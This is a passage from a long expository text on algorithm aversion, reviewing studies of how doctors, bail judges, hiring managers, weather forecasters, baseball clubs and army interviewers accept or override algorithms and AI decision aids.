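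Corey and Merenstein (1987), in *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, tried the formula at a community hospital in Pittsburgh. In the first phase, doctors enrolled 58 of 462 eligible patients (12.6%) by filling in worksheets, only half of which included the table needed to work out the probability. The researchers then dropped the consent forms and the randomisation, left worksheets in a dispenser and cut their own visits to one a week. Doctors now used the formula for 2 of 71 eligible patients (2.8%). The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the first includes patients whose worksheet had no table, but use clearly didn't rise after the researchers removed the research paperwork.

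The formula predicted patients' risks well in Pittsburgh, but its benefit there was uncertain. Among 16 patients sent to an intermediate unit, it seemed to eliminate false alarms, which made up 71% of diagnoses there without it. In the coronary care unit, false alarms were more common with the formula (45% against 18%), though that difference could easily be due to chance. Corey and Merenstein did not claim an overall benefit. The doctors rejected a tool that the larger trial supported, but the results at their own hospital gave them little reason to believe in it.

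The researchers interviewed the six doctors who had used the formula most. None thought they had learned anything new from it, and none wanted to keep using it. More than one complained that a patient with an obvious heart attack on the electrocardiogram could get the same score as one with an old, unrelated conduction fault. After seeing such a case, doctors trusted later scores less. Dietvorst's participants also lost confidence after seeing errors, but these doctors had a better reason because they had found a specific flaw. It justified overriding the formula for patients with that pattern, but not abandoning it for everyone else.

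The benefit was also hard for any one doctor to see. Corey and Merenstein calculated that the 30% reduction in the earlier trial meant the formula changed the decision for only one chest-pain patient in 16. Using it took 30 to 60 seconds per patient, so a doctor would have spent 8 to 16 minutes per changed decision. That is a small burden compared with a needless hospital stay, but a doctor who judged the formula from memory might recall 15 patients for whom it had made no difference.

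Other hospitals tried aids that took much less effort to use, with little more success. Lee, Pearson and Johnson (1995) gave doctors at an urban teaching hospital ready-made risk estimates and recommendations, on flowsheets and stickers, during alternate periods. Across 1,921 patients, doctors admitted 52% when they had the information and 51% when they didn't. They sent 10% to coronary care in both cases. At another university hospital, doctors had a chest-pain rule on the back of the patient's form. They reported looking at it for 115 of 252 patients and changing their decision for one. More senior doctors were less likely to look at it.

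*What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997) gives a different explanation, based on a small rural hospital. Doctors in training there received cards with the formula's probabilities in some weeks and not in others, and the cards made no difference to how often they used coronary care. But the odds of a patient going to the unit had already fallen by more than 80% at least six months earlier, after a talk explaining the formula. By the time of the cards, the doctors were as accurate as the formula at its best, whether or not they consulted it.

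If the doctors had learned from the talk which facts mattered, they had little further need of the cards. The Leeds form may have taught doctors in a similar way. The formula would look like a failure if judged by how often doctors consulted the cards, but learning about it seems to have improved their decisions.

### Effort, distrust and professional standing

Extra work explains part of the disuse. The Leeds program depended heavily on research assistants, and MYCIN would have required a lot of typing. But only one of the six Pittsburgh doctors said time was a problem, and Lee's doctors ignored information they didn't have to calculate. When the risk score was later printed automatically on electrocardiograms in rural hospitals, triage still didn't change significantly, though those doctors were already making appropriate decisions.

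The timing of an aid's advice may matter more than how many seconds the aid takes. A doctor who has already chosen a diagnosis must change their mind to use the advice, while one who gets it at the start can look for evidence on each possibility. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* tested family doctors on nine simulated patients, each with some symptoms that a more common illness could explain. Doctors who received a list of possible diagnoses early were more accurate than those who worked without one.

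Stephen Gehlbach, a physician who wrote a commentary on the Pittsburgh trial, thought that professional standing was the main obstacle. He observed that doctors eagerly adopt new scanners on poor evidence but resist well-tested formulas. He suggested that a scanner doesn't compete with a doctor's thinking, while a formula that diagnoses better makes years of training seem wasted. Another possible explanation is that a scanner supplies new facts, while the formula only combined facts that the doctor already had. All six Pittsburgh doctors said that they had learned nothing new from it. They may have overlooked the value of combining information, rather than felt threatened.

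Gehlbach also pointed out that doctors fear missing an illness far more than treating a healthy person. A doctor who thinks that sending home a patient with a heart attack is 20 times as bad as a needless admission should admit anyone whose risk is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. The formula's lowest possible score was 4%, so it would hardly ever change that doctor's decision. Some of the doctors may have been pursuing a different goal from the designers, who wanted fewer needless admissions. That doesn't show the doctors' goal was right, and Gehlbach thought they exaggerated the benefits of admission.

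A 1980 study by Cummins, cited by Gehlbach, casts doubt on fear of lawsuits as an explanation. It looked at young doctors who ordered X-rays for head injuries. Almost 80% of the X-rays were for patients with none of the warning signs on a well-publicised list. The doctors said they disagreed with the list, felt pressure from patients or peers, or ordered X-rays routinely. Fear of malpractice claims was not an issue for them, though doctors in their first two years may worry less about lawsuits than the senior doctors responsible for them.

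### What patients, colleagues and jurors think of a doctor who uses an aid

Even a doctor who trusts an aid may lose respect by using it. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, asked people to read about a consultation and rate the doctor. The readers in two experiments were students imagining a possible broken ankle or blood clot, and those in a third were 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room. In all three, readers rated the doctor who used no aid highest in diagnostic ability. Telling some of them that a prestigious medical centre had developed the aid didn't remove the difference.

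In a fourth experiment, 131 medical students read about a doctor who followed the aid's recommendation, overrode it, or had no aid. They too rated the doctor with no aid highest, above even the one who overrode the recommendation.

In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) tested whether patients object to doctors seeking any help or only to their using a computer. According to a summary by the patient-safety organisation ECRI, *Why Are Patients More Concerned When Physicians Use Decision Support Tools?* (2013), patients rated doctors more highly on several attributes when the doctors decided alone or after consulting colleagues than when they used a computer. This looks like algorithm aversion rather than a dislike of advice in general. However, patients were less likely to blame a doctor for a bad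 outcome if the doctor had used the aid.

Colleagues may also think less of physicians who use AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 practising clinicians read about a physician and rated the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 when the physician used no AI, 4.99 when the physician used generative AI to check a decision, and 3.79 when AI was the main tool for making it. The clinicians nonetheless agreed that AI could help with accuracy. A doctor who believes the software improves care could therefore still have a reason to hide using it.

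In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in a case where a patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, they judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect the doctor. At least among these mock jurors, following the AI was less legally risky than doctors might imagine.

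All of these studies used written scenarios, so they can't show how much respect doctors lose among colleagues who have known them for years. They also don't show that worries about reputation or liability caused the low use in Pittsburgh. But given their results, we can't safely infer that a doctor who refuses to use an algorithm thinks it is inaccurate.

### How doctors weigh the advice of modern AI

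In the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, described at the start, radiologists made two errors when combining the AI's advice with their own reading. They gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent even though both came largely from the same image.

Radiologists who make the second error, ignoring the overlap between their evidence and the AI's, will be too confident whenever they and the AI agree. Suppose an illness is as likely to be present as absent, and the radiologist and the AI each put the odds at 4 to 1 in its favour. If they relied on unrelated evidence, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If both are reacting to the same shadow on the X-ray, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%. Urging the radiologist to give the AI more weight would correct the first error but could make the second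 worse.

Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history did improve their accuracy. The AI wasn't given the history, so they could add information.

In 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that physicians similarly failed to benefit from a large language model. Fifty physicians worked through written cases using their usual reference sources, and half also had access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

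The researchers had written careful instructions for the model when it worked alone, but the physicians had to decide for themselves what to ask it. A physician who typed a narrow question could get a narrow answer. Some of the gap may therefore reflect unskilled use of the model rather than aversion to good advice.

A later trial by the same group had better results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians decided how to manage patients rather than diagnosing them. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as the model alone. Better AI can't be the main reason for the change, because the model was of the same generation. But the task was different, so the trial doesn't show that doctors had become more willing to accept a model's diagnosis.

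Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at clinics in Nairobi, rather than written cases, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The software ran in the background of the electronic record and alerted clinicians when it detected a possible mistake, much as ONCOCIN had done. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the software. Patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. The clinic company had also promoted the tool through colleagues and given clinicians feedback on their use of it, so the reduction in errors can't be attributed to the software alone.

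Specialists may have less to gain than other doctors. *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists* compared doctors' choices of antibiotic for urinary infections in Lima with those of an AI system. The doctors' choices matched the system's main recommendation in about half of the evaluations, and specialists agreed with it more often than other doctors. When a doctor and the system differed, a panel that didn't know which choice was which usually preferred the system's. As with MYCIN, this shows that the advice was often good, but not that doctors would refuse it, since a doctor can disagree with software without having rejected its advice.

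### Whether use followed proof

By the mid-2020s, many doctors were using AI outside research studies. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of physicians who reported using AI in their work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. About one in five used it to write notes and other documents, which was among the most common uses. Only about one in eight used it to help with diagnosis, hardly more than the year before.

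Most of that growth is therefore weak evidence about algorithm aversion. A doctor who lets software draft a letter saves time and can correct the result, and the software doesn't contradict anyone's clinical judgement. Convenience explains the initial growth better than proof of benefit does, because use was already widespread in the year Goh and colleagues found no significant benefit for diagnosis. The Leeds program also fits this explanation, since doctors in the later trial left much of the work to assistants despite strong evidence from 1972 that the program was accurate.

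Colleagues' influence on whether physicians use AI is harder to judge. The Nairobi clinics relied on colleagues to encourage use, but the American clinicians in Yang's experiment looked down on a physician who depended on AI, even though most American physicians were using it for something at the time. Physicians can evidently use AI widely and still disapprove of some uses. Surveys also can't show whether physicians copied their colleagues or each adopted the same product because it was convenient.

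In breast cancer screening, AI has both performed well in a randomised trial and saved radiologists work. Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system instead scored each mammogram for risk, sent most of them to a single radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard method, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

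The Pittsburgh formula required a busy doctor to fetch a form and spend up to a minute on it, for a benefit the doctor might never notice. The Swedish system reduced radiologists' work, and nobody had to decide for each patient whether to consult it. Radiologists could still disagree with its marks, and they still decided which women to call back. But part of the system's benefit came from directing their attention, which it did even when they disagreed with a particular mark. The trial is therefore good evidence that a hospital can benefit from AI without first persuading each doctor to trust it, but weaker evidence that doctors have become more willing to give up their own opinion.

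### Following the aid when it is wrong

Doctors who accept an algorithm's advice also need to notice its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

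Experience therefore helped, but even experts were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In the chest-pain studies, the more senior doctors tended to ignore the rule. The confidence that leads senior doctors to neglect good advice may also protect them from bad advice, so trying to reduce it could make them follow bad advice more often. A trial with only correct recommendations would not detect this.

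Heavy use may also weaken the skills a doctor needs to overrule the machine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI that points out growths in the bowel during an examination. Their paper, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compares examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The patients and the workload may have changed between the two periods, so the AI may not have caused the whole drop. If it caused even half, doctors missed such growths in about three more patients in every hundred when working without it.

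## Judges, hiring managers and other professionals who can overrule an algorithm

A judge who jails a defendant until trial never learns whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released. Researchers can't observe this either, though they can count the offences of people whom a judge released against an algorithm's advice. Similarly, a firm's records contain no work by the applicants its managers turned down. Any study of overrides in courts or firms therefore has to estimate outcomes that nobody saw.

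### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large city on the American east coast. In each of 37,855 cases, the judge had a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. Each score was the sum of points for facts such as age at first arrest and number of pending charges. Judges overrode about 12% of the recommendations to release and more than half of the recommendations to detain.

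The law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends. Under the law, the judges therefore had the same goal as the algorithm.

Judges differ in how strict they are, and a strict judge may see less misconduct by releasing fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm did would tie with it, however strict the judge was.

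The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges, whom the court assigned to cases almost at random within each shift. Every judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They estimated from this that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. They then repeated the procedure for defendants below each risk-score cut-off to estimate the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at each release rate.

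The conclusions depend heavily on using the random assignment to estimate how many detained defendants would have misbehaved if released. With those estimates, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without them, the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, because the researchers could have assumed only that somewhere between none and all of the detained defendants would have misbehaved. The judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

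About 69% of the judges apparently did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though this estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Of the people judges released, 15.9% misbehaved, slightly more than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. Since 83% of defendants went free at some point before trial, these figures, taken at face value, imply that only about 9% of those who stayed in jail would have misbehaved, so the judges jailed safer people than they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, almost as large as the 1.2-point gap between the two rates.

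The judges might have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates, so the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. By that measure, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### What the better judges did differently

An estimated 10% of the judges, or about six of the 62, improved on the algorithm when they overrode it. Luck alone doesn't explain this, because judges' performance in the earlier half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their performance in the later half, after an adjustment for noise.

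The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for similar defendants, as far as the data showed. Years of experience, political party and having a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, and one result that strong could easily arise by chance.

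The difference seems to lie in how judges used information the algorithm lacked. The researchers built models that predicted the judges' decisions from the algorithm's data, much like what Dawes called bootstrapping. The weaker judges did worse than the models of their own decisions, as most of Goldberg's clinicians had. The better judges outperformed their models, which suggests that they used helpful information outside the data. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

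The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable change in misconduct.

Judges in this court usually decided from the written report, before the hearing and without speaking to the defendant. Their extra information was therefore mostly a few details in that report, such as a description of the charges or an official's note about mental illness. Professionals who can question people and investigate might have more to add.

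Weak judges overrode the algorithm as often as strong ones. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) offers a theoretical explanation. In its model, highly skilled workers sometimes know better than the algorithm, and low-skilled workers never do. Overriding the algorithm is therefore a sign of skill, so low-skilled workers override it too, to protect their reputations, even though they would be more accurate if they always followed the algorithm. The bail data fit this explanation, but they fit overconfidence equally well. Showing people their own error rates might cure overconfidence, but it would do little to stop someone who overrides the algorithm to look like an expert.

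### When the judge has a different aim

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for certain offenders at sentencing, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders who were eligible for a score with those who weren't, before and after the change, rather than judging whether each override was right. If the scores had helped judges choose whom to imprison, reoffending should have fallen among the eligible group. The researchers found no robust evidence that it did, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

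The scores did influence the judges. Nonviolent offenders who scored just below the cut-off for a lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than nearly identical offenders just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative to prison got one.

Much of the disagreement concerned young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants had high scores. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they think young people are less to blame. After judges began receiving the scores, young defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points.

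The judges could have agreed that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still have thought a long sentence undeserved. Someone who judged these sentences only by later crimes would count the leniency as prediction errors. Stevenson and Doleac think earlier studies may have overestimated judges' errors for this reason.

Judges also used their discretion in less defensible ways. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence, partly because judges were more likely to spare white defendants with high scores than black defendants with the same scores. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes another study, which covered more than 50,000 Virginia convictions and also found that racial bias persisted. In that study, a lenient recommendation made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid jail, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for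 fraud and 6% for larceny.

Judges may also follow a score because it protects them. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders allowed longer sentences for those at high risk and didn't encourage shorter ones, yet sentences fell on average. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends does a judge far more harm than locking up someone who wouldn't have. A low score may have protected them from blame for being lenient. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, which is consistent with the recommendation making leniency less risky for the judge. An official who follows an algorithm's advice for protection doesn't have to believe it is accurate.

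### Managers who hired against the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for jobs similar to data entry or call centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. The firms were mainly concerned about turnover, since half of the workers left within 99 days, after weeks of paid training. Introducing the test led to longer stays.

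Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant over one with a higher rating. They reasoned that if managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test didn't measure, those who made more exceptions should end up with better workers. They compared managers at the same location who had similar pools of applicants. For each standard deviation increase in a manager's exception rate, the workers hired stayed about 6% less time.

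They also found a partial substitute for the unseen outcomes. Some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired from the same pool in a later month, so their stays were on record. Green applicants who had been passed over stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so a manager who preferred a yellow applicant to a green one may have lost very little. The evidence against hiring red applicants was clearer. Green applicants who had been passed over stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants about 12% longer.

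The records didn't show job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The results held up when the researchers used only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely. Among the quarter of workers whose hourly output was on record, they also found no sign that the exceptions were more productive workers who left early. But exception rates were not randomly assigned, and the managers who overruled the test most may have been worse recruiters in other ways.

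Frequent overriding was a warning sign in these firms, but not in the bail court, where the best judges overrode the algorithm as often as the worst. An employer who wants to know whose overrides are worth having will usually need to check how they turned out rather than just count them.

### Two scores for the same applicant

Admissions officers choose a class for several reasons, so there may be no correct decision to compare an override with. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this problem by asking only whether a different score would have changed the decision.

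Researchers built two models of similar accuracy for a selective American university. Each model rated applicants from 1 to 10, and their ratings differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's rating the admissions officers saw. If officers relied heavily on the rating, applicants should have done better when officers saw the higher one.

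Applicants were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often when officers saw the higher rating, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that they can rule out effects of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower rating, so a one-point effect would mean that luck had raised an applicant's chances by a quarter.

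The result doesn't show algorithm aversion. Officers may have ignored the ratings, or they may have used them while sensibly treating a 6 and a 7 as nearly the same. The university had presented the ratings as a rough guide to which files deserved attention. The models predicted whom the university would admit, based on its past decisions, so nobody had shown that the models picked good students better than the officers did.

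Other professionals have been able to tell good scores from bad ones. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of workers who screened calls to a child welfare hotline. The workers were less likely to follow the algorithm when it displayed an incorrect score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

### Why experience can work in both directions

An experienced person should be better at spotting an algorithm's mistakes, but may also be more reluctant to take its advice. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury suggest that the benefit of experience levels off, because people learn quickly at first and then more slowly, while their reluctance keeps growing. An algorithm should therefore help people with moderate experience the most.

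They tested this with 154 computer support staff at a large Indian technology company. Each person had four hours to solve four problems by hand and, in most cases, versions of the same four with a new tool. The tool listed likely solutions from a library of about 7,000 and carried out whichever one the person chose. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, though the staff didn't know this figure.

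Only the moderately experienced staff solved significantly more problems with the tool than without it. The most experienced did about equally well either way, and the least experienced did worse with it. Both of these groups often rejected correct suggestions, apparently for different reasons. The least experienced tended to give up on problems that took their colleagues longer to solve, whereas the problems the most experienced gave up on were no harder than the ones they attempted. When the most experienced staff attempted a problem with the tool, they tended to succeed more often than anyone else.

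In interviews, senior staff said they understood how the company's systems fitted together and worried about what an automatic fix might break. They also felt they would be held responsible for any damage. "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook," said one with 13 years' experience.

In normal work, this caution might prevent a serious failure. The experiment counted only how many problems people solved, and the organisers had made sure that a correct solution was always on the list, so caution could only lower the senior staff's scores. The results show that responsibility can make experienced people turn down good advice, but not that they would be better off without the caution.

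The researchers couldn't assign experience at random, and the bail study found no link between experience and the quality of overrides. The rise and fall may depend on the job, and may be weakest where people learn little from years of practice about when the algorithm fails.

### The pair against the better of the two

An employer can compare a person working with an algorithm to the person alone or to the algorithm alone, and the two comparisons often lead to different conclusions. In one experiment, people trying to detect fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI system's help. But the AI alone was right 73% of the time, so their overrides lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points. When the task was identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, but together they were right 90% of the time.

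Both results appear in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answers. If so, people are worst at choosing when to override an algorithm if it is better at the task than they are.

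Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same pattern with generative AI, which produces text or other content. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but trailed whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. If performance follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen performance by a combination would beat one by the better party working alone about 40% of the time.

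Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most researchers never checked whether the person's involvement made the result worse. The comparison is also slightly biased against combinations of person and AI, because luck helps determine which of the two scores higher alone, and the combination is then compared with that higher score.

Teams of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task. This fits Dawes's view that experts should choose and observe the predictors and let a formula combine them. But the researchers warn that these comparisons can't show that dividing the work caused the better results, since the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways.

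The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. Participants typically attended one session with about 30 cases and no practice, and only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people saw the right answer after each case. In studies with this feedback, people working with AI did about as well as the better of the person or the AI alone (0.12). In studies without it, they did somewhat worse (−0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero.

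The contrast was stronger when the AI also explained its advice, with combinations scoring 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. People may need to see outcomes before they can learn which explanations to believe. This idea is promising, but it rests on very few studies, none of which varied the feedback at random. Feedback alone did not help Sieck and Arkes's students. Professionals who have received daily feedback for years are a better test of what learning can achieve.

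### Weather forecasters and daily scoring

Weather forecasters are easier to evaluate than judges and managers because the weather can be observed whatever they forecast. Anyone can compare their forecast with the computer's and with what happened, without having to estimate missing outcomes. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the Brier score in 1950 to grade weather forecasts.

Since the 1970s, American government weather forecasters have received local predictions from a method called model output statistics. A physics model predicts conditions over a wide area. Regression equations then turn this into a local forecast, using the relationship between the model's past output and the weather that followed at each place. If the model usually predicts temperatures that are too high for a certain valley, the equations correct for it. Forecasters can then change the result.

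For a long time, these changes seem to have helped. Nate Silver (2012), in *The Signal and the Noise*, cites the weather service's own figures, which show that forecasters improved on the computer guidance by about 25% for rain and 10% for temperature. But the size of the improvement depends on which guidance the forecasters are compared with. Jeffrey Baars and Clifford Mass (2005), in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Compared to Operational, Consensus, and Weighted Model Output Statistics*, averaged the statistical forecasts from several models and found that the average matched or beat the human forecasters at nearly every location. The forecasters did best on the first day ahead and when temperatures were far from normal.

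Unusual temperatures are roughly where one would expect forecasters to have good reason to overrule a formula, since the data used to fit it include few extreme days. The forecasters had evidently learned something about when to do so. They also show that experts can work with an algorithm for decades without ignoring it or always deferring to it.

Daily scoring probably helped persuade forecasters to accept the guidance, but that is only a reasonable guess. These records measure accuracy, not why forecasters accepted the guidance, and there is no similar group who never saw their scores to compare them with. Forecasters also had other reasons to accept it, because it arrived automatically, unlike the worksheets in the Pittsburgh hospital, and no one can work out the weather days ahead by looking at the sky.

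Competition for an audience can even make forecasts less accurate. Silver reports that when the Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Viewers could have checked the forecasts against the actual weather, but few did. They resent unexpected rain more than an unexpected dry day, so a broadcaster can please them by exaggerating the risk.

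Elections put similar pressure on judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, bail judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then soon returned to normal. Voters may hear about a crime by someone a judge released, but they don't see the judge's error rate. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed when judges followed the algorithm more, so public attention didn't make their decisions noticeably more accurate.

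### Baseball clubs and competition

Baseball clubs traditionally relied on scouts, who judged young players' promise by watching them. In *Moneyball* (2003), the journalist Michael Lewis described how the Oakland Athletics, one of the poorer clubs, used statistics to find good players whom others undervalued. Oakland won 103 games in 2002, as many as the New York Yankees, who spent about three times as much on players. Lewis's scenes of scouts arguing with the club's management are the best-known evidence that scouts resisted statistics, but they come from one reporter's account of one club.

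Players' salaries are firmer evidence of what clubs believed. In *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis* (2006), Jahn Hakes and Raymond Sauer estimated how much different batting skills contributed to winning and how much clubs paid for them. The ability to reach base, which Oakland prized, contributed a lot to winning but had little effect on pay in the years before *Moneyball* appeared, though clubs were paying for it by 2004.

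This is reasonable evidence that competition can make organisations adopt a better method quickly. A club that ignored the statistics lost games to clubs that used them, and everyone could see the results in the league table. But we can't tell from the timing how much of the change came from losing to Oakland and how much from a bestselling book that explained how Oakland did it. Former Oakland executives had also moved to other clubs, and by early 2004 they were running the teams in Toronto and Los Angeles.

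Salaries also can't show that any scouts changed their minds, because an owner who wants to use statistics can hire a manager who already believes in them instead of persuading the scouts. Competition may therefore have worked mainly by changing who made the decisions.

The scouts' knowledge was still useful. Silver, who had designed a statistical system for forecasting players' careers, compared its list of the best young players in 2006 with one from the magazine *Baseball America*. The magazine's list drew on scouts' opinions as well as statistics. By 2011 its players had contributed 630 wins to their clubs, by a standard measure of players' value, compared with 546 for the players on his system's list. One comparison can't settle which method is better, but scouts could see things that the statistics did not yet show, such as how well a young player threw or whether his body was likely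 to fill out.

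## Experiments and records from the armed forces and national security agencies

Armies have to judge people, as firms and baseball clubs do, and an army interview was one of the first settings where staff objected to Meehl's approach and then accepted it. In 1955 the Israeli army asked Daniel Kahneman, a 21-year-old lieutenant who later won a Nobel prize for research on judgement, to redesign the interview it used to place recruits in the infantry, artillery or tank corps. Until then, interviewers had chatted with each recruit for 15 minutes and then made up their minds. According to RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* (2011), this method predicted recruits' performance very poorly.

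Kahneman wrote a fixed set of questions about the recruit's civilian life, which interviewers used to rate six traits. He recalled that these included "masculine pride" and "sense of obligation" in an autobiographical essay quoted in *My intellectual heroes part 3* by the blogger albertcory50. Clennett (2024) adds in *Recruiters have much to thank Daniel Kahneman for although its mostly ignored* that Kahneman told the interviewers to score each trait as accurately as possible and "leave the predictive validity to me". Dawes later recommended the same division of labour.

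The interviewers disliked it. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman recalls one of them complaining that he was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he had interviewers pause after scoring all six traits, form an overall impression of the recruit and record that too. A summary on the website Margin Notes calls this the "close your eyes" step.

The sum of the six ratings predicted soldiers' performance much better than the interviewers' overall evaluations had under the old system. To Kahneman's surprise, the new "close your eyes" scores did just as well as the sum, and he gave the two equal weight in the final formula. The concession seems not to have reduced accuracy. Kahneman had changed the questions, the scoring and the method of combining the answers all at once, but since intuition did as well as addition once interviewers had the right facts, much of the improvement probably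 came from collecting better information. Careful scoring doesn't always make intuition accurate, however, and it didn't for Einhorn's pathologists.

Most of this evidence is Kahneman's own recollection, including the claim in The Wall Street Journal's *Daniel Kahneman* that the army later found the system produced better assignments. Clennett reports that the army was still using the interview when Kahneman visited his old base 47 years later. That shows lasting acceptance, but the army had no comparison group of interviewers without the compromise, so we can't tell whether it won them over. The army can also order its interviewers to use a form. Tubiana and Ben-Shakhar, in *An Objective Group Questionnaire as a Substitute for a Personal Interview*, later tried to replace the interview with a questionnaire, hoping to save staff time while predicting success in training at least as well.

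Placing recruits is much more like the problems Meehl studied than like choosing targets, because the army processed a steady flow of similar cases and officers could report a few months later how each soldier had done.

### Professionals who discounted everyone's advice

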